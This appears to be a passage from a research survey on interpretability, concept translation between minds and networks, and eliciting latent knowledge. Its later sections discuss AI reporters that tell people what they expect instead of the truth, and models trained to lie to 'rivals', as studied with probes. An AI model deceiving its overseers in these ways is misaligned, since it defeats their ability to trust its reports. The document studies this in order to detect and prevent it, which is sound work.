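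A model can also use a concept in some tasks but not others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The swap changed the model's answer to "French" when they asked which language the passage was in, and it changed the model's example of a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still produced fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings for all three tasks, but replacing it changed the output in only two. Someone who tested only the continuation might have concluded that the model never used this representation.

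### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) turned such interventions into a general test of whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers first match each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network's activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations.

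Suppose we think a network calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 = 49 by first adding the numbers in brackets and storing their total, T. To test this, we also run the network on (1 + 2) × 2 + 7, then copy the part of the activation that our map assigns to T from the second run into the first. If our account is right, the network will now calculate with 3 instead of 21 and answer 13. The share of such interventions that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

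The test can distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answers. A network that doubled each number in the brackets before adding would also answer 49, but it would have no total of 21 to replace.

Researchers usually require the map to be linear, although the definition does not. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that without this restriction, any network can be mapped to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%, even though the models could not do the task.

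The result is possible because a flexible map can act as a lookup table, performing the computation that we attribute to the network. If every input produces a different activation, the map can identify the input from the activation, work out what value the algorithm would give T, and assign that value to the activation. When we change T, the map can choose an activation that happens to make the rest of the network produce the output the algorithm predicts.

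The partition model has the same weakness. When every input has its own cell, every set of inputs is a concept, so we learn nothing about the network by finding that it "has" a particular one.

Limiting the map to linear functions rules out the lookup table, but it assumes that networks store concepts linearly, which is not always a safe assumption. Pierucci and colleagues cite research that found days of the week arranged in a circle inside a language model, which no single direction can capture. The Othello probes also show that a linear test can fail on one description of the board and succeed on another. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because once we allow nonlinear maps, we have no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

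One reply is to judge a map by how well it predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that what a system computes is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. A map that follows the network's own organisation should still work on sentences with new names or a different structure, but there is no reason to expect this of a lookup table fitted to one set of sentences.

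Researchers can also settle on the map before they intervene. Nanda and colleagues trained their probes to read the board, not to change the model's moves, so the drop in errors could not have come from fitting the map to the intervention. The Jacobian lens is also fixed beforehand, because its directions come from ordinary texts. Gurnee and colleagues made the same exchange, such as "France" for "China", in questions about a country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the new concept's answer became the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. Most failures occurred where the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens. In those cases, the lens may have missed the model's representation of the concept, or the model may have reached the answer without using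 a representation that the lens can read.

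## Do separately formed minds arrive at the same concepts?

If two agents usually form the same concepts, translating between them mostly means matching labels, but otherwise a translator has to approximate each foreign concept by combining concepts that fit it badly. The theorem about natural latents doesn't settle which case is typical, because an agent need not use the variables that would guarantee a translation. Researchers have looked for evidence in human languages and in neural networks.

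### Colour words in Russian and Berinmo

English has one basic word for blue, but Russian speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. The two Russian categories subdivide the English one, so "blue" translates exactly as "*goluboy* or *siniy*", but English has no basic word for either.

English speakers can see the difference and say "dark blue". Pierucci and colleagues use the Russian case to point out that having a word for something is different from having a representation of it. Psychologists therefore also test whether people tell two colours apart more easily when the colours have different names.

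Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, timed Russian and English speakers as they distinguished shades of blue. Russian speakers were faster when one shade was *goluboy* (light blue) and the other *siniy* (dark blue). This advantage disappeared when they did a verbal task at the same time, but not a spatial one, so they were probably naming the colours silently. English speakers had no such advantage, according to Scientific American's *Our Language Affects What We See*. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) re-tested the finding with the same tasks, and other researchers cite their experiments among those in which colour words did not affect performance.

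Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has five basic colour terms to English's eleven, and some of them cut across English categories instead of merging them. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* describes one Berinmo category, *nol*, that covers most of what English speakers call green and blue, and another, *wor*, that covers part of green, yellow and orange. Both words overlap "green" but neither fits inside it, so the outer translation of "green" includes both and the inner translation includes neither. The overlaps also link green, blue, yellow and orange, so all four fall into a single cell of the meet.

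The Dani of New Guinea have only two colour terms, but in earlier research their memory for colours had seemed much like that of English speakers. Psychologists studied the Berinmo, another New Guinea people, to check this result. *Colour categories in a stone-age tribe* (Davidoff, Davies and Roberson, 1999) reported that the Berinmo results did not support universal colour categories. *Color categories are not universal* (Roberson, Davies and Davidoff, 2000) followed with a larger set of naming, memory and learning tests.

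Davidoff and Fagot describe the main test in *Cross-species Assessment of the Linguistic Origins of Color Categories*. A participant saw a colour and, five seconds later, had to pick it out from two samples. English speakers did better when one sample was blue and the other green than when both were shades of blue. Berinmo speakers did better only when the two samples had different names in Berinmo, and the boundary between green and blue gave them no advantage.

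Five seconds is long enough to name a colour silently and remember the name, so this could again be an effect of words on memory. Another problem, according to the review of earlier work in *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, is that colour vision is naturally more sensitive near the blue–green border, and that the advantage there often disappears once researchers make all the pairs equally hard to distinguish. But greater sensitivity should help Berinmo speakers too, so it can't explain the difference between the groups by itself.

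Infants may form some categories before they learn words for them. Several studies have found signs of colour categories in infants as young as four months. Davidoff and Fagot criticise the methods of these studies but concede that the findings are hard to explain if colour categories come purely from language. In their own experiments, people distinguished colours better across a category boundary than within a category, but baboons did not.

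### Why colour vocabularies resemble one another

Paul Kay and Terry Regier, who argue that colour naming has universal tendencies, replied that Berinmo is less unusual than it seems. They compared it with eight other languages that have five basic colour terms. All nine have separate words for dark colours, light colours, the red region and the yellow region, and a fifth word that covers both green and blue. Davidoff and Fagot answered that languages with the same number of terms still draw their boundaries in different places.

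One explanation for the resemblance is that vocabularies balance simplicity against accuracy. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, express both in bits. Let M be the speaker's impression of a colour, W the word the speaker chooses, and U the colour itself. The complexity of a vocabulary is the mutual information I(M;W), and its accuracy is I(W;U). An efficient vocabulary minimises

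F = I(M;W) − β I(W;U),

where β says how much accuracy matters.

Suppose light red, dark red, light blue and dark blue are equally common. A speaker never confuses red with blue, but is only 75% sure whether a shade was light or dark. Four vocabularies then compare as follows:

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| one word for every colour | 0 | 0 |
| "red" and "blue" | 1 | 1 |
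| "light" and "dark" | 1 | 0.19 |
| a word for each colour | 2 | 1.19 |

"Red" and "blue" carry far more information than "light" and "dark" for the same complexity, because each word groups colours that the speaker might confuse anyway. Using four words instead of "red" and "blue" adds one bit of complexity but only 0.19 bits of accuracy. Of these four vocabularies, "red" and "blue" is best for any β between 1 and about 5.3.

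Zaslavsky and colleagues took real vocabularies from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. They added English and left 15 survey languages out of the quantitative tests because some chips had too few responses. All the tested languages came close to the theoretical limit. The best-fitting β averaged about 1.03, which means accuracy counts only slightly more than simplicity.

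To test whether any sensible vocabulary would be similarly efficient, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 artificial variants of each language by shifting all its color categories around the circle of hues. Each variant had as many words as the original, but the boundaries between its categories fell in different places. The original was more efficient than all its variants for 93% of the languages, and more efficient than most of them for the rest.

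The test depends on how often people need to mention each colour, which nobody has measured directly. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated it from the naming data, and checked the fit on languages they had left out of the estimate. When they assumed instead that all colours come up equally often, the average mismatch between real and ideal naming rose from 0.18 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The theory also predicts that the simplest vocabularies will have a prominent word for yellow, but the simplest ones in the survey have words for black, white and red.

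As β increases, the ideal vocabulary gains categories, largely by dividing existing ones. Two efficient languages with different values of β should therefore differ mainly in how fine their categories are. Translating between colour vocabularies would then mostly lose detail, and boundaries that cut across each other, as in Berinmo and English, would cause smaller errors.

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play a game that required them to communicate about colours. The networks developed vocabularies with much the same balance of accuracy and complexity as human ones. This balance therefore does not seem to require human biology, though it did depend on the networks using discrete symbols.

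But a vocabulary can be efficient without matching anyone else's. Davidoff and Fagot cite simulations in which robots with human colour vision arrived at the same categories only if they communicated. Efficiency may narrow the choice but still leave several good sets of categories, and a community has to settle on one.

### Quantifiers

Colour is a favourable case because human eyes are so similar. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) extends the approach to more abstract vocabulary, including quantifiers such as "some", "most" and "few". Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed in 1981 that every simple quantifier is monotone or a conjunction of monotone quantifiers. "Many" is monotone because if many people ride a heavy bike to work, many ride a bike to work. "Few" is monotone in the opposite direction. "An even number of" is not monotone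 in either direction, since each additional cyclist changes whether it is true.

This rule excludes most possible concepts. If ten people might cycle to work, the number who do is between 0 and 10, which gives 11 states and 2,048 possible concepts. The rule allows only 67 of them: the empty concept and those that cover an unbroken run of numbers, such as "at least three" or "between three and five". An interpreter who knew nothing else about a language could discard about 97% of the candidate meanings for one of its simple quantifiers.

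Linguists disagree about whether any such rule is free of exceptions. The rule also covers only simple words, and English speakers easily understand the phrase "an even number of".

### How to compare two neural networks

Researchers compare two networks by giving both the same inputs and checking how the inputs relate to one another within each network. They can't match the activations one by one, because the order of activations is arbitrary and one network may have more of them than the other. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), computes the similarity of every pair of inputs in each network, then scores how closely the two sets of similarities match.

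Another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, uses only the closest inputs. Let N₁(i) be the k inputs whose activations lie closest to those of input i in one network, and let N₂(i) be the same for the other network. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k.

Suppose three networks each place six words along a line:

| | dog | wolf | trout | salmon | oak | pine |
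|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Network C | 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 200 | 201 |

With k = 1, any two of these networks score a perfect 1, because in each one "dog" is closest to "wolf", "trout" to "salmon" and "oak" to "pine". But in network B, "wolf" is closer to "oak" than to "trout". Networks A and C have the groups in the same order, although the gaps between them are about ten times as wide in C.

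### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which suggests that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow more capable, even when some learn from text and others from images. They suggested that these representations are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give the vision model a set of pictures and the language model their captions. Huh and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar representations on both global and local measures.

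*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that much of the global trend came from model size. CKA gives even unrelated activations a positive score, and this score grows as the activations have more dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Larger models also tend to have more layers. Because nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, researchers usually compare every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the larger models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

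To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times and set a threshold that only 5% of the scores from shuffled captions exceeded. A real score counts only to the extent that it exceeds this threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.40 and the real score is 0.55, the calibrated score is (0.55 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.25.

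Calibration was tested on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For mutual nearest neighbours, with k = 10, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Width has little effect on that measure, since two unrelated networks would share only about 1% of their neighbours (10 in 1,023) by chance.

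Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that capable networks converge on which inputs are close to each other. They found no such agreement on how far apart the inputs are, even for close neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 still indicates some global trend, and they describe their result as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper adds a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. It connects all the inputs in each network with the shortest possible set of links, then counts the links the networks share. Networks A and B above share three links out of five,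 and A and C share all five.

On this measure too, vision and language models agreed more as they grew more capable, even after calibration. The trend faded when You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to match. They gave each shared link a weight of exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)|/τ), where d₁ and d₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two networks. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 1, a link twice as long in one network as in the other counts for half. At τ = 0.01, a difference of just 1% reduces the weight to 0.37. Separately trained networks can be expected to fail so strict a test, but the results suggest that the overall arrangement of inputs converges along with their immediate neighbourhoods.

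Agreement about neighbours helps most with translating broad concepts. If mammals lie close together in both networks, a few known examples are enough to find the region for "mammal" in each. Finding an exact boundary, such as an oil price of $100, takes more than agreement about neighbours and a few examples.

### Translating embeddings without paired examples

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to translate between two embedding models is to run the same texts through both and fit a map to the resulting pairs of embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents a method, vec2vec, that needs no pairs. It learns an adapter for each model that maps the model's embeddings into a shared space, and then it translates from that space into the other model's embeddings.

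In one test, vec2vec translated embeddings of 65,536 texts into those of a model called GTR, in batches of 8,192. For 99% of the texts, the closest GTR embedding in the batch was the one for the same text. A baseline based on optimal transport, which matches two sets of points with the least total mismatch, got almost none right. Translations can be close to the correct embeddings on average and still fail to pick out the right texts. The baseline's translations had an average cosine similarity (which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction) of 0.70 to the correct embeddings, compared with 0.80 for vec2vec.

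Without pairs, a method has to rely on irregularities in the data. For example, two agents who knew that low oil prices were far more common than high ones could spot the reversed phrase book without comparing any reports. The success of vec2vec suggests that collections of text embeddings are irregular enough that only one good match exists.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Gröger and colleagues' finding that distances don't agree, because they compared vision models with language models, whereas vec2vec translated between two text models and could learn a flexible map. Vec2vec's test texts also came from the same collection as its training texts, which makes the task easier. Vec2vec matches whole texts, so a person would still have to find which part of an embedding represents a given concept.

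### Features from different random starts

Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into a list of features, can be used to compare networks concept by concept. Interpreting such a comparison requires knowing how much the features vary between autoencoders trained on the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random numbers they started from. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features and was trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs.

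The pattern held across three language models and two datasets. It was worse for a newer design that keeps only a fixed number of features active at once than for the older design that penalises active features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break down the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

The network was the same each time, so its concepts can't explain the differences. Anyone who finds that two networks share few features should first check how many features two analyses of the same network share.

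Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, show that the disagreement is less serious than the 30% figure suggests. For each feature, they estimated the chance that a similar one would appear in another run. Features that reliably reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the model's output. The unstable ones had little effect, and most responded to rare details of wording.

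The unstable features also fell within regions of the activation space that did reappear. Suppose the activations in some region vary in two dimensions. One autoencoder might describe them with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The two pairs have no direction in common, but they span the same plane. In such cases, comparing whole regions can reveal agreement that comparing individual features would miss. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs to build autoencoders that were more stable and just as good at reconstruction.

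### Why two networks might agree

Networks may converge because the world favours certain concepts, or because they learned from similar data. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier researchers named training data, scale and training objectives as shared causes. Language models learn from text whose writers had already sorted the world into human concepts. Some of the vision models in the comparison also learned from labels or captions that people wrote. Others learned from images alone, so they are better evidence that the shared structure comes from the world, although people still chose what to photograph.

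Why two existing models share a concept makes little difference to someone translating between them, because a concept that both copied from people is as easy to match as one they discovered independently. The reason does matter for predictions about future systems. If convergence depends on human data, a system that learned mostly from its own experiments might develop less familiar concepts.

High average agreement can also hide rare exceptions. Two networks could have no neighbours in common for 10 of 1,024 inputs and still score 0.99. If those 10 inputs were the only ones that showed a reactor close to failure, a translation that worked everywhere else would be useless for its purpose.

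Even if separately trained networks learn the same concepts, people may not be able to understand them. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two such networks could converge on a distinction for which people have no adequate concept.

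## How can a translation of what a network knows be told from a guess at what people would say?

Nanda and colleagues could check what their probes found in the Othello network, because anyone with the list of moves can work out the board position. When people have no such check, a reporter that only gives the answers they expect can be mistaken for one that translates well. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem with an imaginary vault in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the ARC report on getting an AI system to answer from its own model of the world.

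### The diamond in the vault

The vault holds a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. A neural network, the predictor, receives a possible plan for operating the machinery and video from the vault's camera, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program tries many plans and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they have to judge by the video. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows a picture of it, so that the video looks excellent. But the network that predicts the video can get it right only if its calculations somehow reflect the screen. In this sense the network knows about the tampering, and the diamond's owner would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

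To get answers, the owner trains a reporter, an extra network that receives a question along with the predictor's internal calculations. The training questions are about situations simple enough that people are sure of the answers. The owner hopes the reporter will also answer correctly about situations people can't judge.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator translates the predictor's representations into human concepts. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator can find the points that contain the diamond and check whether they are inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

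| Situation | In the training data? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing happens | yes | yes | yes |
| a thief takes the diamond in full view | yes | no | no |
| a thief takes it behind an obvious screen | yes | no | no |
| a thief takes it behind an undetectable screen | no | no | yes |

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so their answers there don't show which is which. If people mislabel some situations, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

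Both reporters also map the predictor's states to human ones. Let s′ be a state in the predictor's model, O′(s′) the video it predicts for that state, and h(v) the state a person would infer from a video v. The direct translator uses a map c to take s′ directly to the human state c(s′). The human simulator gives h(O′(s′)), the state a person would infer from the predicted video. When the screen is undetectable, c(s′) is "diamond gone" and h(O′(s′)) is "diamond safe".

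### Better training data

One remedy is to collect harder questions with reliable answers. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive other people, and then reveal what happened. A reporter that simulated the deceived observers would make mistakes in training. But a reporter that simulated a more thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, might make none in training and then fail later, when a plan relied on physics that nobody understands.

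People could use AI assistants to learn that physics, but this might take far more computation than training the predictor did. They could instead have a computer search for the model of the world that best predicts the videos, and then adopt that model themselves. But the best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "thief", in which case people who adopted it could predict the videos without knowing how to label anything else.

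Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the case where the network makes predictions with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the difficulty is finding the correspondence. A familiar example is a network that represents the world as atoms while people think in terms of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but unlikely to occur in practice, and worry more about networks whose internal variables are not recognisable as abstractions at all.

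### Three penalties and their counterexamples

When two reporters fit the data equally well, training can still favour one of them by penalising some feature of the other. Christiano and colleagues first consider penalising complexity. A human simulator has to include a human's whole model of the world, whereas a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms.

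Suppose the human model takes 10 million bits to describe. If the translator needs 1,000 bits for each of 2,000 concepts, it takes 2 million bits, and the penalty favours it. But if the predictor's ontology is so different that each concept needs 10,000 bits, the translator takes 20 million bits and the penalty favours the simulator. The simulator stays the same length because it reads only the plan and the video, whose format doesn't depend on the predictor's ontology.

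Training a separate reporter for a single question would help, because the translator would then need only one definition, while the simulator would still need the human model. Christiano and colleagues reply that there is no obvious limit to how complicated even one definition could become. In this example, though, the definition would have to be a thousand times longer before the simulator was the shorter of the two.

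A penalty on computation time works similarly. To answer a question, a human simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the video, while a direct translator can look up results that the predictor has already calculated. But if the predictor has 10 trillion variables, the translator may have to look up a great many of them for a single answer. The simulator's work stays the same, as long as the training questions don't require very difficult inferences. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less discouraging, because well-chosen questions might give direct translation a lasting speed advantage.

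Another option is to penalise a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor calculates late. Suppose a thief takes the diamond at noon, and the only visible clue is a tear that appears in the screen an hour later. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated events up to noon, but a human simulator can't answer until the predictor has calculated the tear.

The counterexample is a more careful thief, who first makes sure that the camera will always show the diamond and steals it only if nobody will ever find out. Once the tampering succeeds, the predictor can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can infer whether the thief will take it. A reporter could save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can infer either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It would finish before the direct translator, but its answer would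 be wrong if the thief then took the diamond.

These arguments don't show how often the penalties would fail in practice. ARC rejects a strategy as soon as somebody can describe a plausible network that would defeat it. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some strategy could meet this standard.

### Does the problem depend on different ontologies?

One response to ARC is that training may produce the direct translator by default. Neural networks often generalise the way people hope, although many other functions would fit their training data. Christiano and colleagues also find it plausible that the most natural way to answer questions is to translate what the predictor has already computed. But most evidence of good generalisation comes from tasks that people can check and describe in their own concepts, and there is no similar record for networks with an unfamiliar ontology.

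Other readers have pointed out that many of the counterexamples don't involve a mismatch between ontologies. The undetectable screen deceives people even if the predictor has a variable for "the diamond is in the vault". ARC replies that the early counterexamples are more general, but the later ones do depend on a mismatch. ARC also assumes throughout that a correct translation exists and that the AI system could find it easily, much as a physicist can relate quantum theory to tables and chairs. The concern is that training may not reward the system for using that translation.

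*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. In the paper's example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't check its answers about sunshine directly. An agent that gives whatever answer their evaluation would accept therefore does as well in training as an honest one.

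In this model, the agent and its developers share a name for every variable, so nothing needs translating. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce an honest agent, and it doesn't rule out methods that use the network's internals, such as ARC's penalties.

A difference in ontology matters mainly because it weakens those methods. If the predictor had a single variable for "the diamond is in the vault", a direct translator could be very short, and a penalty on complexity would usually favour it over a model of a person. Language models may be an exception because they learn to predict human writing, so a reporter built on one might be able to reuse an existing model of what people would say with little added complexity.

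*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes conditions under which examples that people understand determine the translation. It assumes that the examples are varied enough and that the strength of each human feature is a weighted sum of the strengths of the AI system's features, which the paper calls a linear ontology translation.

In the vault, let d be 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it isn't, and let f be 1 if a screen shows a picture of the diamond in its place and 0 otherwise. "The diamond is there" is then d, and "the diamond appears to be there" is d + f. If f is 0 in every training example, the two always have the same value in training. One correctly labelled example with d = 0 and f = 1 would tell them apart. But people can label such an example correctly only if they notice the screen, and the network may use a different feature to represent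 screens that people can't detect.

### Would a safe translator need to know what people value?

There is a broader reason to think that an automatic translator can't be both safe and useful if it learns only from easy factual questions. Suppose a method takes a finite set of cases that people can label correctly, and produces a reporter that is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", and to answer "yes" in at least one case outside the set. That "yes" must be right, so people can add the case to the set and run the method again.

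If this works every time and the number of cases is finite, repeating it eventually finds every case where the true answer is "yes". The method would then extend human concepts to even the strangest cases.

Extending a concept to unfamiliar cases seems to require knowledge of human values, because how people extend it depends on what they use it for. If a machine turned a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, the dog's organs would look healthy, but it would starve because its body couldn't use ordinary food. A diamond mirrored in the same way would be as good as the original. A method that extended "healthy" and "diamond" correctly to these cases, or recognised that it shouldn't extend them, would need information about what people want from dogs and diamonds. By assumption, its training data contains only answers to factual questions, so it is unclear where that information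 would come from.

Critics reply that the surprising part of the argument is an assumption. The process can continue only if, for every larger set of easy cases, some network computes what the reporter needs to answer yet another case. This is already implausible if the meaning of "healthy" depends on people's aims in some of those cases, and if all the cases have clear answers, the process never has to settle the unclear ones.

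Another option is to let a reporter answer "unclear". The owner could then choose a plan under which the diamond is clearly safe, without deciding whether a heap of diamond dust still counts as the diamond. The argument's defenders reply that recognising unclear cases takes knowledge of values. For example, a dog owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing unclear about the mirrored dog.

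The argument doesn't prove impossibility, and its defenders haven't shown that the process would reach every case if there were infinitely many. It is also less of a threat to ARC's project than to more ambitious ones, because ARC counts a reporter as a failure only if it gives a clearly wrong answer to a straightforward question, such as "Is the diamond behind that screen?"

### Looking for truth without labels

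If a reporter learns to imitate human judgements because it trains on them, one solution is to train without any. In 2022 Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on pairs of contradictory statements, such as a question followed by "yes" and the same question followed by "no". The probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises

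(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from assigning 50% to everything. The two terms sum to 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) recount in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that, on ten datasets, this method did better than asking the model directly. In 2023, however, Farquhar and colleagues showed that the method can find a property other than truth, such as whether a character in the prompt agrees with the statement. If the character accepts exactly one statement in each pair, a probe for the character's opinion satisfies the formula as well as a probe for truth does. The same is true of a probe that predicts what people would confidently believe.

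The ARC report had considered a related idea, penalising reporters whose answers are inconsistent across situations. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some dishonest reporter could always pass such checks, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth.

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on two Llama 3.1 models. Some used no labels, and others used labels only for a much easier task. In one experiment, the methods chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation instead changed the accuracy of most methods by at most 5 points, and changing the tense by at most 2.

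In another experiment, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. The exception was a group of methods that combined many probes.

One result offers some support for good generalisation by default. Canavan and colleagues tested methods for telling malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones when at least 99% of the available examples were safe. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only one method, a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on the model with 8 billion.

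All these experiments use concepts that people already have, including truth, political leaning and malice. They test whether a method picks the right familiar concept, which a translator also has to do, but not whether it can assemble a human concept from unfamiliar parts.

### When the right answer and the expected answer differ

Another approach is to train a model to give wrong answers that researchers can recognise. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to answer incorrectly in marked contexts. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover the correct answers from the models' activations even when the outputs were wrong.

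*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how such probes can mislead. In its game, the prompt gives a language model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A researcher who trains a probe for the secret value only on conversations with allies faces the same ambiguity as the vault's owner. The labels fit both the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give, because the two are always equal in those conversations.

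Jayabahu used rewards to train a version of Google's Gemma 2 until it gave a false answer in every rival conversation tested. In those conversations, the probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value, which is almost perfectly backwards. Its AUROC for the expected answer would be 0.994. Probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the true value perfectly from the same layer. With only the first probe, a researcher might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

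Those probes also had about twice as many examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. They needed correct labels for rival conversations, and for the vault that would mean labels for the undetectable thefts, which nobody has.

In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes on a Llama model instructed to deceive rivals. He trained both on conversations with allies, one with the system prompt used in the test and the other with a different prompt. Both probes scored perfectly on new ally conversations, but on the same set of rival conversations the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986. Even a perfect score on questions that people can answer may therefore be weak evidence of how a probe will do on questions they can't.

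The prompt in this game states the secret value, so the probe may just be reading a copy of it. When the model had to infer the value, none of the versions tested reliably deceived rivals.

Other tests also use questions whose answers people can check. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) asks a model each question five times in the model's usual role as a helpful assistant, and discards the question if the answers disagree with the known truth. It then has the model play a character who denies the facts, and tests whether probes can still recover the model's usual answer. This is a reasonable way to study lying, but the filter removes every question where the model might know something that people don't.

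A network would be easier to question if it represented the truth separately from what people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides some evidence of such a separation. The probe direction for what people in a past era believed was nearly at right angles to the direction for truth. However, the paper cautions that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

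### Describing the evaluator

Training could also make the weakness of human judgement explicit. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the evaluator to each training example, then describes a better evaluator when the model is used. In the vault example, one might train the reporter on answers labelled "judged by someone who can see only the video", and later ask for answers that would satisfy someone who can see everything.

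In one test of the idea, a small language model checked one-digit sums. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong sum and s points for accepting it, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5 and represented how strongly the evaluator favored agreement. When the prompt included s during training and set it to 0 in the test, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without this information. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs whose results varied widely, and the method failed in three of them.

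The test required generalizing only slightly beyond the training data. Whenever s was below 1, the basic reward already favoured rejecting wrong sums. In the vault example, people could describe an evaluator who sees everything, but they couldn't reward the reporter as that evaluator would.

### Reading out hidden knowledge

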